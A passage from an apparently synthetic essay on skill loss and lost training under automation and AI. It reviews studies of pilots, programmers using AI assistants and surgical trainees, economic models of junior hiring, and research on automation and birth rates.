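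The experimenters asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills by following along while the computer flies. If so, skill loss depends partly on how people use a machine, but pilots who are easily distracted may have been worse navigators all along.

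### Programmers learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. Both tasks required Trio, a software library for programs that do several things at once. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research, most were junior engineers and none knew Trio. The assistant could write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI.

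The programmers with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17 percent lower on the quiz, a gap Shen and Tamkin equate to two grade points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those with it. Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the lower scores reflect a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill.

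Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants into six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked for explanations or otherwise thought the problem through, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions might have learned more under any conditions. Participants also had instructions to finish as fast as possible, which probably made them more tempted to let the AI do the work than they would be in a job where they had to maintain the code for years.

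AI agents, which edit a program directly, leave even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

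When all the students had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't. They started from better code, which apparently made up for understanding it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. People who take work back from a machine also inherit what it produced, which can make the work easier or harder to resume regardless of their skill.

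*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern of forgetting. At a later test, 41 percent of the students who had used ChatGPT could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of those who had worked without AI. However, recall of submitted code is not a direct measure of programming ability.

The earlier paper *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no harm from using an AI code generator. One week later, beginners who had used one did slightly better than others on a test without it, though the difference could be due to chance. They had also had to modify code by hand after writing it with the AI, which may be why they learned as much as the others. This would fit Bainbridge's view that people need practice with feedback.

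Experienced developers may be losing some of that practice. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If their reports are accurate, developers still have to make the difficult interventions but with less preparation, much as Bainbridge described. The survey did not test whether their skills had changed.

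The table sorts the main studies by the effect that each design can detect.

| Study | People tested | When they worked without the tool | What a drop could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Between days with AI | Loss or removal effect |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 6 of them experienced | For months after the AI had gone | Lasting loss |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 airline pilots | One day in a simulator | Loss or removal effect, with no earlier score to compare |
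| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior programmers | Right after the task | Failure to learn |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Right after the task | Failure to understand one's own program |

### How fast a skill comes back

When people return to a job, the time they need to recover a skill matters more than how much of it they have forgotten. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus took less time to relearn lists of syllables he could no longer recite than he had taken to learn them. A test of recall alone would have missed what he retained. Similarly, a nurse who fumbles on her first morning back may need a week or a year to become reliable again, and it is hard to tell which from that morning's performance.

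Most of the studies above tested people only once or over a short period, so they don't show how long recovery takes. The Norwegian trial gives a rough indication, because its experienced doctors performed an average of 174 examinations each after the AI was removed. If their performance dipped at first, it recovered quickly enough that the dip did not show in the average. A dip that short would add very little to the re-entry cost.

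The 1971 experiment suggests that retraining should focus on procedures and judgment, since the pilots' control of the aircraft held up well without practice. This probably applies only to people who once learned the physical skill thoroughly, and it may not apply to trades like welding, where the physical skill is most of the job.

These findings can't be extrapolated very far in time. The pilots in that experiment stopped for four months, while a labor shortage could last thirty years. By then many of the experts would have retired, and the difficulty of resuming the work without machines would depend less on how quickly people recover a skill than on how long it takes to train a beginner.

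### Recurrent training in aviation

Aviation tries to prevent skill loss. Under the rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a private pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still take off in good visibility without passengers. The limit is six months for instrument flying, which demands more mental work. Airlines also give their pilots recurrent training, and many let them switch off some automation in flight for practice.

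Practice protects only the skills that people practice. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator study, 11 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot but with the computer's steering cues, and only two at least sometimes flew without either. Seven said that their recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the false readings no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may consist of a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had foreseen this difficulty. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended teaching general strategies. She also recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator.

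She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Airlines have a strong reason to pay for it, since a pilot may need the skill on the next flight, but an employer who might want people back in thirty years has a much weaker one. Suppose practice costs 4 a year and would save 200 in retraining after thirty years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the saving is worth about 46 today and the practice costs about 61 in the same terms, so the employer would let the skill lapse even if the return to human work were certain.

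A government could still decide to pay to preserve a skill, as the US Navy did when it revived celestial navigation. Aviation is therefore a good model of how to preserve skills, but it is hard to predict from it whether employers will do so without rules.

### Why forgetting is not lock-in

In the earlier example of a firm whose machines had worn out, lock-in occurred only if re-entry cost more than 100. If its former workers needed only a refresher course costing 20, the firm would go back to human labor. Yet their test scores might have fallen as far as those of workers in a firm that had to spend 300.

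How hard it is to repair a loss of skill depends mostly on conditions outside the individual worker. As in the town with the welding school, the same decline is fairly easy to repair while other employers maintain the skill, and much harder once none do. Tests of individuals can measure the decline, but they cannot show whether other employers in a country still maintain the skill.

Failure to learn is the greater danger over several decades, because a refresher course does not help someone who never had the skill. The experiments with programmers show how easily this failure can begin, but the participants had spent at most 35 minutes on Trio and could have learned it properly the next day. A trade would lose its teachers only if beginners kept missing out on practice for most of a working lifetime, which depends heavily on how many beginners employers still hire.

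## Employment data and models on training the next generation

Teaching beginners is expensive, so employers need a reason to keep hiring them. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane imagines a twelve-year-old apprenticed to a sculptor in ancient Athens. The apprentice fetches lumber, hauls marble and cleans up after everyone, and chores like these help cover the cost of a beginner's training. Many professions still work this way, but AI systems can now do a growing share of the chores.

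### How juniors pay for their training

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down and people learn it mainly by working alongside them. Few beginners could afford to buy this knowledge, and they would struggle to borrow the money because a bank cannot repossess knowledge if the loan goes bad. Employers have little reason to teach it for free, just as firms had little reason to retrain David's typists. The economist Gary Becker described this problem for all skills that workers can take to another employer.

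Firms can recover the cost of training junior workers by billing clients for their work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, and so earns back the cost of training her before she can leave.

Suppose that training a junior auditor costs a firm 100 in wages and senior staff's time. While she learns, she does routine checks worth 80, so the net cost is 20. Once trained, she will earn the firm 30 more than it pays her, and she and her later employers will gain another 120 from the training. The firm hires her. Then software becomes available that does the same checks for 10. Her routine work is now worth only 10 to the firm, so the net cost of training her rises to 90 and the firm stops hiring juniors, even though training one would still create benefits of 150.

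The firm's decision is sensible, since it would get only 30 of the 150. The auditor could change the decision by working for 60 less, which would be a good investment for her if she had the money.

### When trainees have less to offer

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model an expert and a trainee who has no money. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the trainee also cannot simply promise to pay later, so the expert stretches out the training and has her work for less than the value of what she produces.

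In a simplified version with invented numbers, the interest rate is 10 percent and a trainee works without pay until she is fully trained. She can quit at any time and earn whatever she is able to produce by then. An expert's income that starts in ten years is worth about 37 percent as much today as one that starts now, so a trainee with ten years to go will stay only if she could currently earn no more than 37 percent of an expert's income. The expert teaches her enough to earn that much at the start, then lets her skill grow by about 10 percent a year. Longer training would give him more years of free work, but from a less skilled trainee. Ten years maximizes the value of her unpaid work to him, at about 3.7 years of an expert's output in today's money.

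If AI lets an untrained person produce 80 percent as much as an expert, a trainee could earn that much from the first day, so she will stay for only about 2.2 years. Her work in that time is worth about 1.8 years of an expert's output. If teaching her costs the expert the equivalent of 2 years' output, he will no longer take her on.

AI can also make experts more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and more to offer near the end of their training. Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above the constant e, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, the training period shrinks, and further advances in AI can end training altogether. In the example, the ratio is 100 to 80, or 1.25. If AI also tripled experts' output, the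 ratio would be 300 to 80, or 3.75, which is above the threshold.

The outcome depends on two fast-changing numbers that few employers have measured. Rayo suggests to Kellogg Insight that trainees could accept lower pay after training, or governments could offer grants or loans. He prefers that universities teach more general principles, so that graduates start out better than AI.

### Learning from the wrong people

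A profession can lose expertise even if it hires as many beginners as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each project requires a fixed amount of routine work. Experts give machines whatever part of it machines can do, and novices do the rest.

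Novices all want to learn from the best experts. But they have no savings, and wages cannot fall below zero, so they cannot bid against each other for places with those experts. When machines take over more of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices, and those they turn away go to weaker experts. Production increases at once, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts can now run projects. But the next generation learns from worse teachers and passes on what it learned.

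In Ide's numerical illustration, extra automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately becomes about 68 percent higher than it would have been, but it then grows by 10 percent per period instead of about 30 percent. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation. Three periods is about thirty years if each period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests.

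The best experts would keep more novices if somebody paid them the full value of what they teach. Because nobody does, they keep fewer, and much of the loss falls on the people who would have learned from them directly or, later, from their students.

The harm depends on several conditions. If machines save experts so much supervision time that they can run many more projects, the best experts may teach more novices than before. Ide finds that this does not happen when machines are only slightly better than novices, or when the remaining human tasks still take up most of the expert's attention. Automating work that teaches novices nothing does no harm, and a technology that creates new tasks for them speeds up growth. Even when growth slows, total welfare falls only if people give enough weight to the future.

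Growth in the basic model also comes entirely from novices copying the best experts, which probably exaggerates the long-run loss, since machines improve too. But some evidence suggests that a first job has lasting effects. Ide cites research by Oyer, who found that economists who enter a weak job market start at lower-ranked institutions and remain less productive for years. Nobody has yet tracked where juniors displaced by AI end up.

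### A trap with two equilibria

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing lock-in. In its model, workers learn from every task that firms have not automated. Once they have learned enough, they become managers and use the same technology to create new tasks. A firm has no reason to consider the learning that its automation prevents, because workers can take their skills to any employer in the industry. A single worker cannot stop the automation by accepting lower pay either, because the firm automates a task for many workers at once.

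If people learn a lot on the job, two stable outcomes are possible with the same technology at the same price. In one, beginners do many tasks, learn quickly and become skilled managers who create more tasks. In the other, firms automate so much that beginners learn little or nothing. Cheaper technology makes the first outcome better and the second worse. Afrouzi and colleagues call the worst case a human-capital trap. Firms make roughly the same profit in both outcomes, so they have little reason to work toward the better one.

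The town with the welding school had two equilibria for a similar reason, but here going back is hard because of how people learn. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automation and subsidizing the creation of new tasks. A general tax on the technology could backfire because it would also discourage managers from using it to create work.

The model shows that such a trap is possible, but it provides no evidence that any real profession is in one. When people learn less from their work, the model has only one equilibrium and the trap disappears.

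### Surgical trainees and robots

Robotic surgery shows how a machine can remove a trainee's part in the work while leaving the expert's. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee helps with small steps and gradually takes on larger ones. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do most of the operation alone.

For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five sites, then interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. The usual way of learning worked well in open surgery, but trainees had a much smaller role in robotic surgery, and only a minority became competent at it. Those who did had often broken with accepted practice by specializing early at the expense of their general training, rehearsing away from real operations, and taking on difficult work with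 little supervision.

This is good evidence for the mechanism in the models, because the trainees were still in the operating room with experts to learn from and lacked only a useful job to do. Surgeons still controlled the robot, so hospitals needed as many skilled surgeons as before. Beane did not follow the trainees long enough to see whether a shortage of robotic surgeons developed. Hospitals could also have avoided much of the problem by giving trainees more time at the console, which would have slowed operations but required no new technology.

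### A ten-year pause in recruitment

A hypothetical profession illustrates the size and timing of a loss of experts. Its 100 experts are evenly spread in age, and each works for 30 years after a 10-year training period. About 3.3 experts retire each year, so the profession recruits 3.3 trainees a year to replace them and has 33 in training at any time. In year 0, employers decide that machines can do the trainees' work and stop recruiting. In year 10, they change their minds and resume recruiting at the old rate.

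| Year | Trainees, old rate resumes | Experts, old rate resumes | Experts, double intake in years 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 30 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 40 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 50 | 33 | 100 | 133 |

Nothing seems to go wrong during the pause, because people already in training continue to qualify. The number of experts begins to fall only after year 10, when employers have already reversed their decision. It reaches 67 in year 20 and stays there for two decades, because new experts only replace those who retire. It recovers between years 40 and 50, when the missing recruits would have retired.

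An employer who counted trainees would see a problem in the first year, rather than after ten years of watching only the number of experts.

In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) finds a similar delay in a model of a firm that adopts AI. The firm loses no output until it runs short of senior staff in 2032. It cannot properly do 1.5 percent of its work by 2035, rising to 9 percent by 2050. These dates depend on assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how fast AI learns what seniors know, so they are at most rough forecasts.

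### What could shorten or lengthen the gap

If the profession doubles its intake between years 10 and 20, it has 100 experts again by year 30, twenty years sooner than it otherwise would. However many people it recruits, none of them qualify before year 20. But unless the profession cuts recruitment again, it will have 133 experts in year 50, and twice the usual number will retire over the following decade.

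Keeping older experts at work helps sooner. If everyone who would have retired after year 10 stays for another five years, the number of experts in year 20 is 83 instead of 67. This is a realistic option in an aging country, but it only delays the loss of experts.

AI tutors might shorten training. If training took five years from year 10 on, the first new experts would qualify in year 15, and the number of experts would again fall only to 83. Ide allows that AI could spread tacit knowledge by giving novices many examples and guidance on demand. The trials with programmers suggest that how much trainees learn depends largely on whether they ask AI for explanations or for finished work. A tutor also needs current material. Catrinescu reports that monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum whose answers helped train the first language models, fell from more than 200,000 in 2014 to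 about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before those models existed, and AI companies have other sources, but knowledge that experts no longer write down is harder for any tutor to teach.

A shortage of teachers could make the gap much longer. The profession normally has three experts for each trainee. With a doubled intake, it would have only one by year 20. If experts can handle that, the faster recovery works. But if each trainee needs at least three experts, even recruitment at the old rate would hit the limit between years 17 and 18, when the profession has 75 experts and 25 trainees. It would have to stop recruiting again for a while, and afterward the experts could at most replace themselves. The profession would permanently settle well below 100 people, even though employers had wanted to go back since year 10.

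Most professions probably have more spare teaching capacity than this, but the last case shows how a temporary pause in training could become permanent even if no machine prevented it from resuming. This would be most likely in small trades taught one-on-one, and least likely where a few teachers can instruct a classroom.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known employment data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a large language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two highest-ranked fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other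 three fifths.

The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had also grown by 10 percent. It is at 89 percent of its starting level rather than 110 percent. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 percent.

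Two details fit the models of training. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which is how a pause in recruitment begins. The decline was also concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than to support it. If the invented profession recruited 19 percent fewer people for ten years, it would have about 94 experts in year 20, which would be a noticeable shortage but would not come close to ending the profession.

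Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in some exposed occupations was already following a different trend before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for occupations' education levels, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

Unemployment figures are less alarming. Rost and Stephany (2026) report in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute notes that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause.

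These findings are consistent with the payroll gap. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer but now sells insurance is employed, but she won't train younger programmers. The supply of experts depends more on which jobs young people enter than on whether they have jobs.

Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite work by Arntz and colleagues, who found no statistically significant link in Germany between exposure to AI and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements across 110 economies fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

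Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked half of the managers to imagine a lasting need for extra staff to do standardized entry-level work, and the other half to imagine the same need for entry-level work that requires judgment. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring when the work required judgment, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. If employers act on these answers, juniors may keep some of the work that teaches them most. But the managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced people.

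### Is remote work to blame?

Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, so Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is premature to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring. They used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. According to Rost and Stephany, the link between AI and junior hiring weakens when Lambert and Schindler also account for remote work.

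The timing of the decline in junior hiring supports the remote-work explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming gives the same reason for suspecting remote work. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for remote jobs and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

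Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work. They add that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening since. The decline began early, which is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT triggered it, but this does little to explain why the gap grew between 2025 and 2026. AI probably explains part of the recent widening, though nobody can yet say how much.

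Remote work can damage training even without machine labor. Ide cites a study of a large American company by Emanuel and colleagues, in which younger engineers who sat near experienced coworkers got more feedback and later wrote better code. If remote work is the main cause, a profession could still run short of experts, but machine labor would not be responsible, and bringing people back to the office might be enough to fix the problem.

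### Jobs, expertise and Japan

These employment data measure jobs, not expertise. A fall in junior jobs leads to a loss of skill only if the missing beginners would have become experts, if they do not learn the work elsewhere, and if the profession still needs as many experts as before. With AI, it may need fewer. The oldest members of the group Brynjolfsson and colleagues first observed in 2022 are still under 30, so any shortage of experts in a profession with long training would be years away.

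The data also come mostly from the United States, which does not have Japan's labor shortage. American employers who hire fewer juniors are turning away people who want to learn. A Japanese employer may automate a junior job because nobody applied, as fewer young people reach working age each year. In that case nobody has lost a training place, and removing the machine would not produce another expert. A shortage can even help beginners, because employers competing for them have a reason to offer better training. The danger in Japan would come later, if young people wanted the work again but employers no longer offered places to learn it.

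## Models and population data on automation and birth rates

A trade can only recover if there are enough young people to learn it. According to the hypothesis of irreversible dependence, machine labor makes recovery less likely by weakening the pressure to raise births. Automation could change how many children people have by affecting their pay, free time and chances of finding a partner. It could also make governments and employers care less about low birth rates, because they no longer expect to need the workers. These two effects need not go together. For example, parents in a highly automated country could have slightly more children while their government gave up its family policy.

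### A model of AI and family size

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which young households work, save and choose how many children to have, then live on their savings if they survive into retirement. Each child takes up time that the parents could have spent earning money. With the preferences Yango assumes, the number of children per household, n, follows a short formula:

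n = (w + d) / (κw(2 + βγ))

Here w is the wage for working full time, d is the household's income from owning firms, and κ is the share of the household's time that each child takes. γ is the chance of surviving into retirement, and β is the weight people give to the future. The top of the fraction is what the household would have if it worked all the time, and κw is the pay it gives up for each child.

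Yango sets κ at 0.1949, β at 0.96 and γ at 0.93 so that the average household has two children. The formula gives two children only if dividends equal about 13 percent of the full-time wage. The table shows the formula's results for other combinations of wages and dividends.

| Full-time wage | Dividends | Children per household |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8 | 2.00 |
| 110 | 12.8 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 2.02 |
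| 50 | 12.8 | 2.23 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.77 |

Yango finds that better AI raises fertility slightly and attributes this to an income effect: richer households can afford more children, which outweighs the higher pay they give up to raise them. The formula suggests a somewhat different reason, which is that fertility rises only when dividends grow faster than wages. For a household with dividends, a higher wage alone slightly lowers the number of children, because parents give up more pay for the time they spend on them. A household without dividends has the same number of children at any wage.

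AI has a tiny effect on fertility in Yango's simulation. A typical improvement in AI raises wages by about 0.027 percent and fertility only marginally. A rise in life expectancy of the same statistical size lowers fertility by about 0.2 percent, because people save more for a longer retirement. Longevity accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in fertility in the model, but Yango warns that this figure describes how the model works and doesn't measure what has driven birth rates historically.

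### If AI replaces workers

The effect on wages depends on how easily employers can swap labor for AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, Yango's baseline, a 1 percent rise in the wage relative to the price of AI makes firms use about 2 percent less labor relative to AI. Ten percent more AI then raises output per worker by about 1.4 percent, but the displacement of labor offsets about 1 percentage point of that gain, so the wage rises by about 0.35 percent. More AI lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above about 3.03, where displacement outweighs the gain in output per worker.

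Yango considers an elasticity above the threshold empirically implausible, citing estimates that mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and reach about 1.3 at most. But these estimates are for capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Past machines usually needed people to operate them. The hypothesis of irreversible dependence concerns machines that replace workers almost entirely, so a baseline in which AI helps workers cannot settle it.

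However, elasticity can be high in one job without being high across the whole economy. If robots replaced nearly every warehouse worker but teachers and electricians remained hard to replace, the national figure could stay below 3. The reassuring baseline may describe an economy that has automated some trades completely, but it is a poor guide to one that has automated most trades.

Even within the model, the effect of near-total substitution on births is unclear. Yango concludes that the effect on fertility turns negative above the threshold, but also reports that the small increase in the simulations fades until it is negligible. According to the formula, fertility could even rise if wages fell and dividends did not, as in the fourth row of the table, because parents would give up less pay for each child and still have their dividends.

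That result depends heavily on who owns the machines. Yango gives every working household an equal share of the firms, whereas most real workers live mainly on their wages. The model also leaves out food, housing and school fees. A couple whose pay had halved would have more time for children in the model, but in reality they might not be able to afford a home with room for them. If these costs were included, a large fall in wages would probably reduce births among people who own little.

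Two other features of the model make it a loose fit for Japan or South Korea. Each young household is replaced by n young households in the next generation, so with n = 2 the workforce doubles every generation instead of shrinking. The model also has the improvement in AI fade over time, while the hypothesis concerns a lasting change.

In the formula, n depends much more strongly on κ, the time that children take. If κ fell by 10 percent and nothing else changed, n would rise from 2 to about 2.2. Yango therefore favors policies that reduce this time over attempts to control the pace of automation. Machines could provide some of this reduction by taking over chores at home.

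### Robots, marriage and births in the United States

The best direct evidence comes from industrial robots. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021) compared 741 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, between 2005 and 2016. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its industries in 1990 and the number of robots those industries later installed nationwide. A zone with many car workers, for example, counts as highly exposed. Because American booms and slumps could also affect robot purchases, they used only the variation in exposure predicted by robot adoption in the same industries in Europe.

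When a zone gained 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation, its overall fertility stayed about the same, but births within marriage fell by 12 percent and births outside marriage rose by 15 percent. In an average year, about 34 of every 1,000 women aged 16 to 50 had a child within marriage and 20 had one outside it, so the changes amount to about 4 fewer births within marriage and 3 more outside it per 1,000 women. Divorce rose by 9 percent and cohabitation by 10 percent. Marriage fell by 1 percent, which could be due to chance.

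Anelli and colleagues suggest that robots made men less attractive as husbands. In zones more exposed to robots, men's incomes fell by 5.8 percent, while women's fell by 1.6 percent, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. More women also joined the labor force. Both the fall in men's pay and the narrower income gap between men and women could discourage marriage, and it is not possible to separate the two effects with these data.

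This is fairly good evidence that robots can change families without changing the number of births. It applies less well to East Asia, where few births are outside marriage. If robots reduced births within marriage there by a similar proportion and unmarried couples didn't make up for it, the total would fall. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, also sees a change in the United States, where births to teenagers used to offset part of the decline in births when men lost industrial jobs. Teenage births have since dropped so sharply that she expects a smaller offset in future.

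However, the American robots often competed with men who already had jobs. A robot that fills a vacancy in a country short of workers does not take away anyone's pay, at least at first, so the damage to marriage may be smaller in the countries the hypothesis is about. Comparing zones within one country also cannot show effects that are the same in every zone, such as those of cheaper cars or a change in national family policy.

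### Other ways AI could affect births

Adserà describes four ways AI could affect fertility, the first of which is through the labor market. Workers who become more productive with AI may find it easier to afford a family, but those whose jobs it replaces may put off having children. AI could also change the gap between men's and women's pay, extend working hours by monitoring employees more closely, or make hours more flexible.

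Household machines could affect birth rates through the same channel. Adserà cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom, who estimated on average that 39 percent of the time spent on domestic tasks could be automated within ten years. Their estimates were 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for caregiving. A robot that can clean but can't look after a baby would relieve parents of only part of the work, though in Yango's terms even a modest saving in time could matter more than AI's effect on wages.

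The second channel is reproductive medicine, where AI may help clinics choose embryos and make fertility treatment succeed more often. The third is dating apps, which influence who meets whom. Adserà expects them to pair people with similar education more often, but also cites German research in which highly educated women who met their partners online had higher marriage rates. Finally, algorithms choose much of what people read about the right age for parenthood and the cost of children, which might influence how many children people want.

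Her essay describes possible effects without estimating their size, and it mainly concerns inequality between groups. If fertility treatment improved for rich couples while poorer couples lost stable jobs, the gap between them would widen even if total births stayed the same. The essay therefore gives no clear reason to expect AI to raise or lower total births.

### Fewer births and higher output

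Governments often justify measures to raise the birth rate by predicting that a smaller workforce will make the country poorer. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction on seven decades of data. It compares countries' birth rates with how much their economies later grew, accounting for differences in initial income and in the numbers of younger and older workers.

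According to MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a birth rate one percentage point lower is associated, across countries, with about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult after 40 years and 29 percent after 60. Total output seems to be unaffected. If low births make a workforce one fifth smaller than it would have been, each adult has to produce 25 percent more to keep total output the same, and the estimated increases are close to that.

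(The birth rate here is the yearly number of births per 100 people, which differs from the total fertility rate. The world average fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, so one percentage point is about half of that entire fall.)

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gain to induced automation. As evidence, NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) reports that countries with fewer births had more patents for labor-saving technology, more high-tech exports and faster productivity growth. These countries also accumulated more capital, although in standard growth models a shrinking workforce discourages investment. Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that the gain came from more women working, better education or a shift out of farming. Their explanation is consistent with how farmers responded, on a much smaller scale, to the Mississippi flood and the end of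 the bracero program.

Fewer births make a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues studied deaths in the Second World War. Civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much, while most military deaths were of young men. Output per person was later higher in countries that had lost more soldiers and lower in those that had lost more civilians. This suggests that employers automate because young workers are scarce, and that a smaller population does not by itself raise output per person.

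The wartime test is clever but hard to interpret. Countries with many civilian deaths had often also suffered bombing, occupation and mass murder, which could have held back their economies for decades regardless of changes in age structure. Low fertility also differs from war deaths because it makes each new generation smaller than the last, rather than removing part of one generation.

### Doubts about the output result

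The economics blogger Noah Smith has published the most detailed criticism. He points out that the comparison between countries loses statistical significance when Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, urbanization and region. The estimate also shrinks as they add controls, which suggests that other differences between countries might explain the rest of it. NBER nevertheless describes the results as robust to these controls. Smith's caution seems right for the comparison between countries, because birth rates in 1950 were correlated with many things that also affect growth.

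Smith also objects to the claim that lower birth rates leave total output unaffected. The estimate is close to zero but very imprecise. For growth between 1970 and 2020, it is consistent with a birth rate one point lower going with total output anywhere from about 22 percent lower to 30 percent higher. Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that lower birth rates reduce total output, but they could have missed a large reduction.

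The results for regions within the United States are more precise and show faster wage growth where births had been lower. Smith doubts the explanation here as well. After 1970, talented people and high-tech companies moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which already had low birth rates. These moves could have raised wages there even if employers had plenty of young workers.

Smith cites researchers who reached different conclusions. Maestas and colleagues found slower productivity growth in American states that aged faster, and Hayashi found that further falls in births do harm once fertility is below replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that both results are sensitive to the choice of sample or controls, and that studies finding harm have usually covered shorter periods.

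Findings on how robots affect pay also seem to conflict. Anelli and colleagues found that total income fell by 4.2 percent in zones with more robots, and Smith notes that Acemoglu's earlier work also found that robots lowered wages. The findings may be compatible if automation raises wages when it replaces missing workers and lowers them when it replaces workers who are still looking for jobs. Smith's objection would still apply to the future, because AI systems may spread much faster than the workforce shrinks.

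The greatest difficulty is extrapolating to today's birth rates. South Korea has 0.46 births per 100 people and Japan about 0.6, so neither rate could fall by another full percentage point. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who argues that total fertility rates of 1.56 and 0.75 belong to different regimes. After a century, about 40 percent of a population would remain at 1.56 and about 3.5 percent at 0.75. The seventy years of data include nothing comparable to the decline at 0.75.

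Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the future may differ. MIT mentions that China's working-age population could fall from 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, and asks whether the country's investment in robots will be enough. Countries in the data could buy machines invented elsewhere, but if most countries shrink at once, fewer people may be left to invent them. Jones (2020) raises this problem in *The End of Economic Growth?* for models in which growth depends on people discovering new ideas.

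### What remains of the economic case for births

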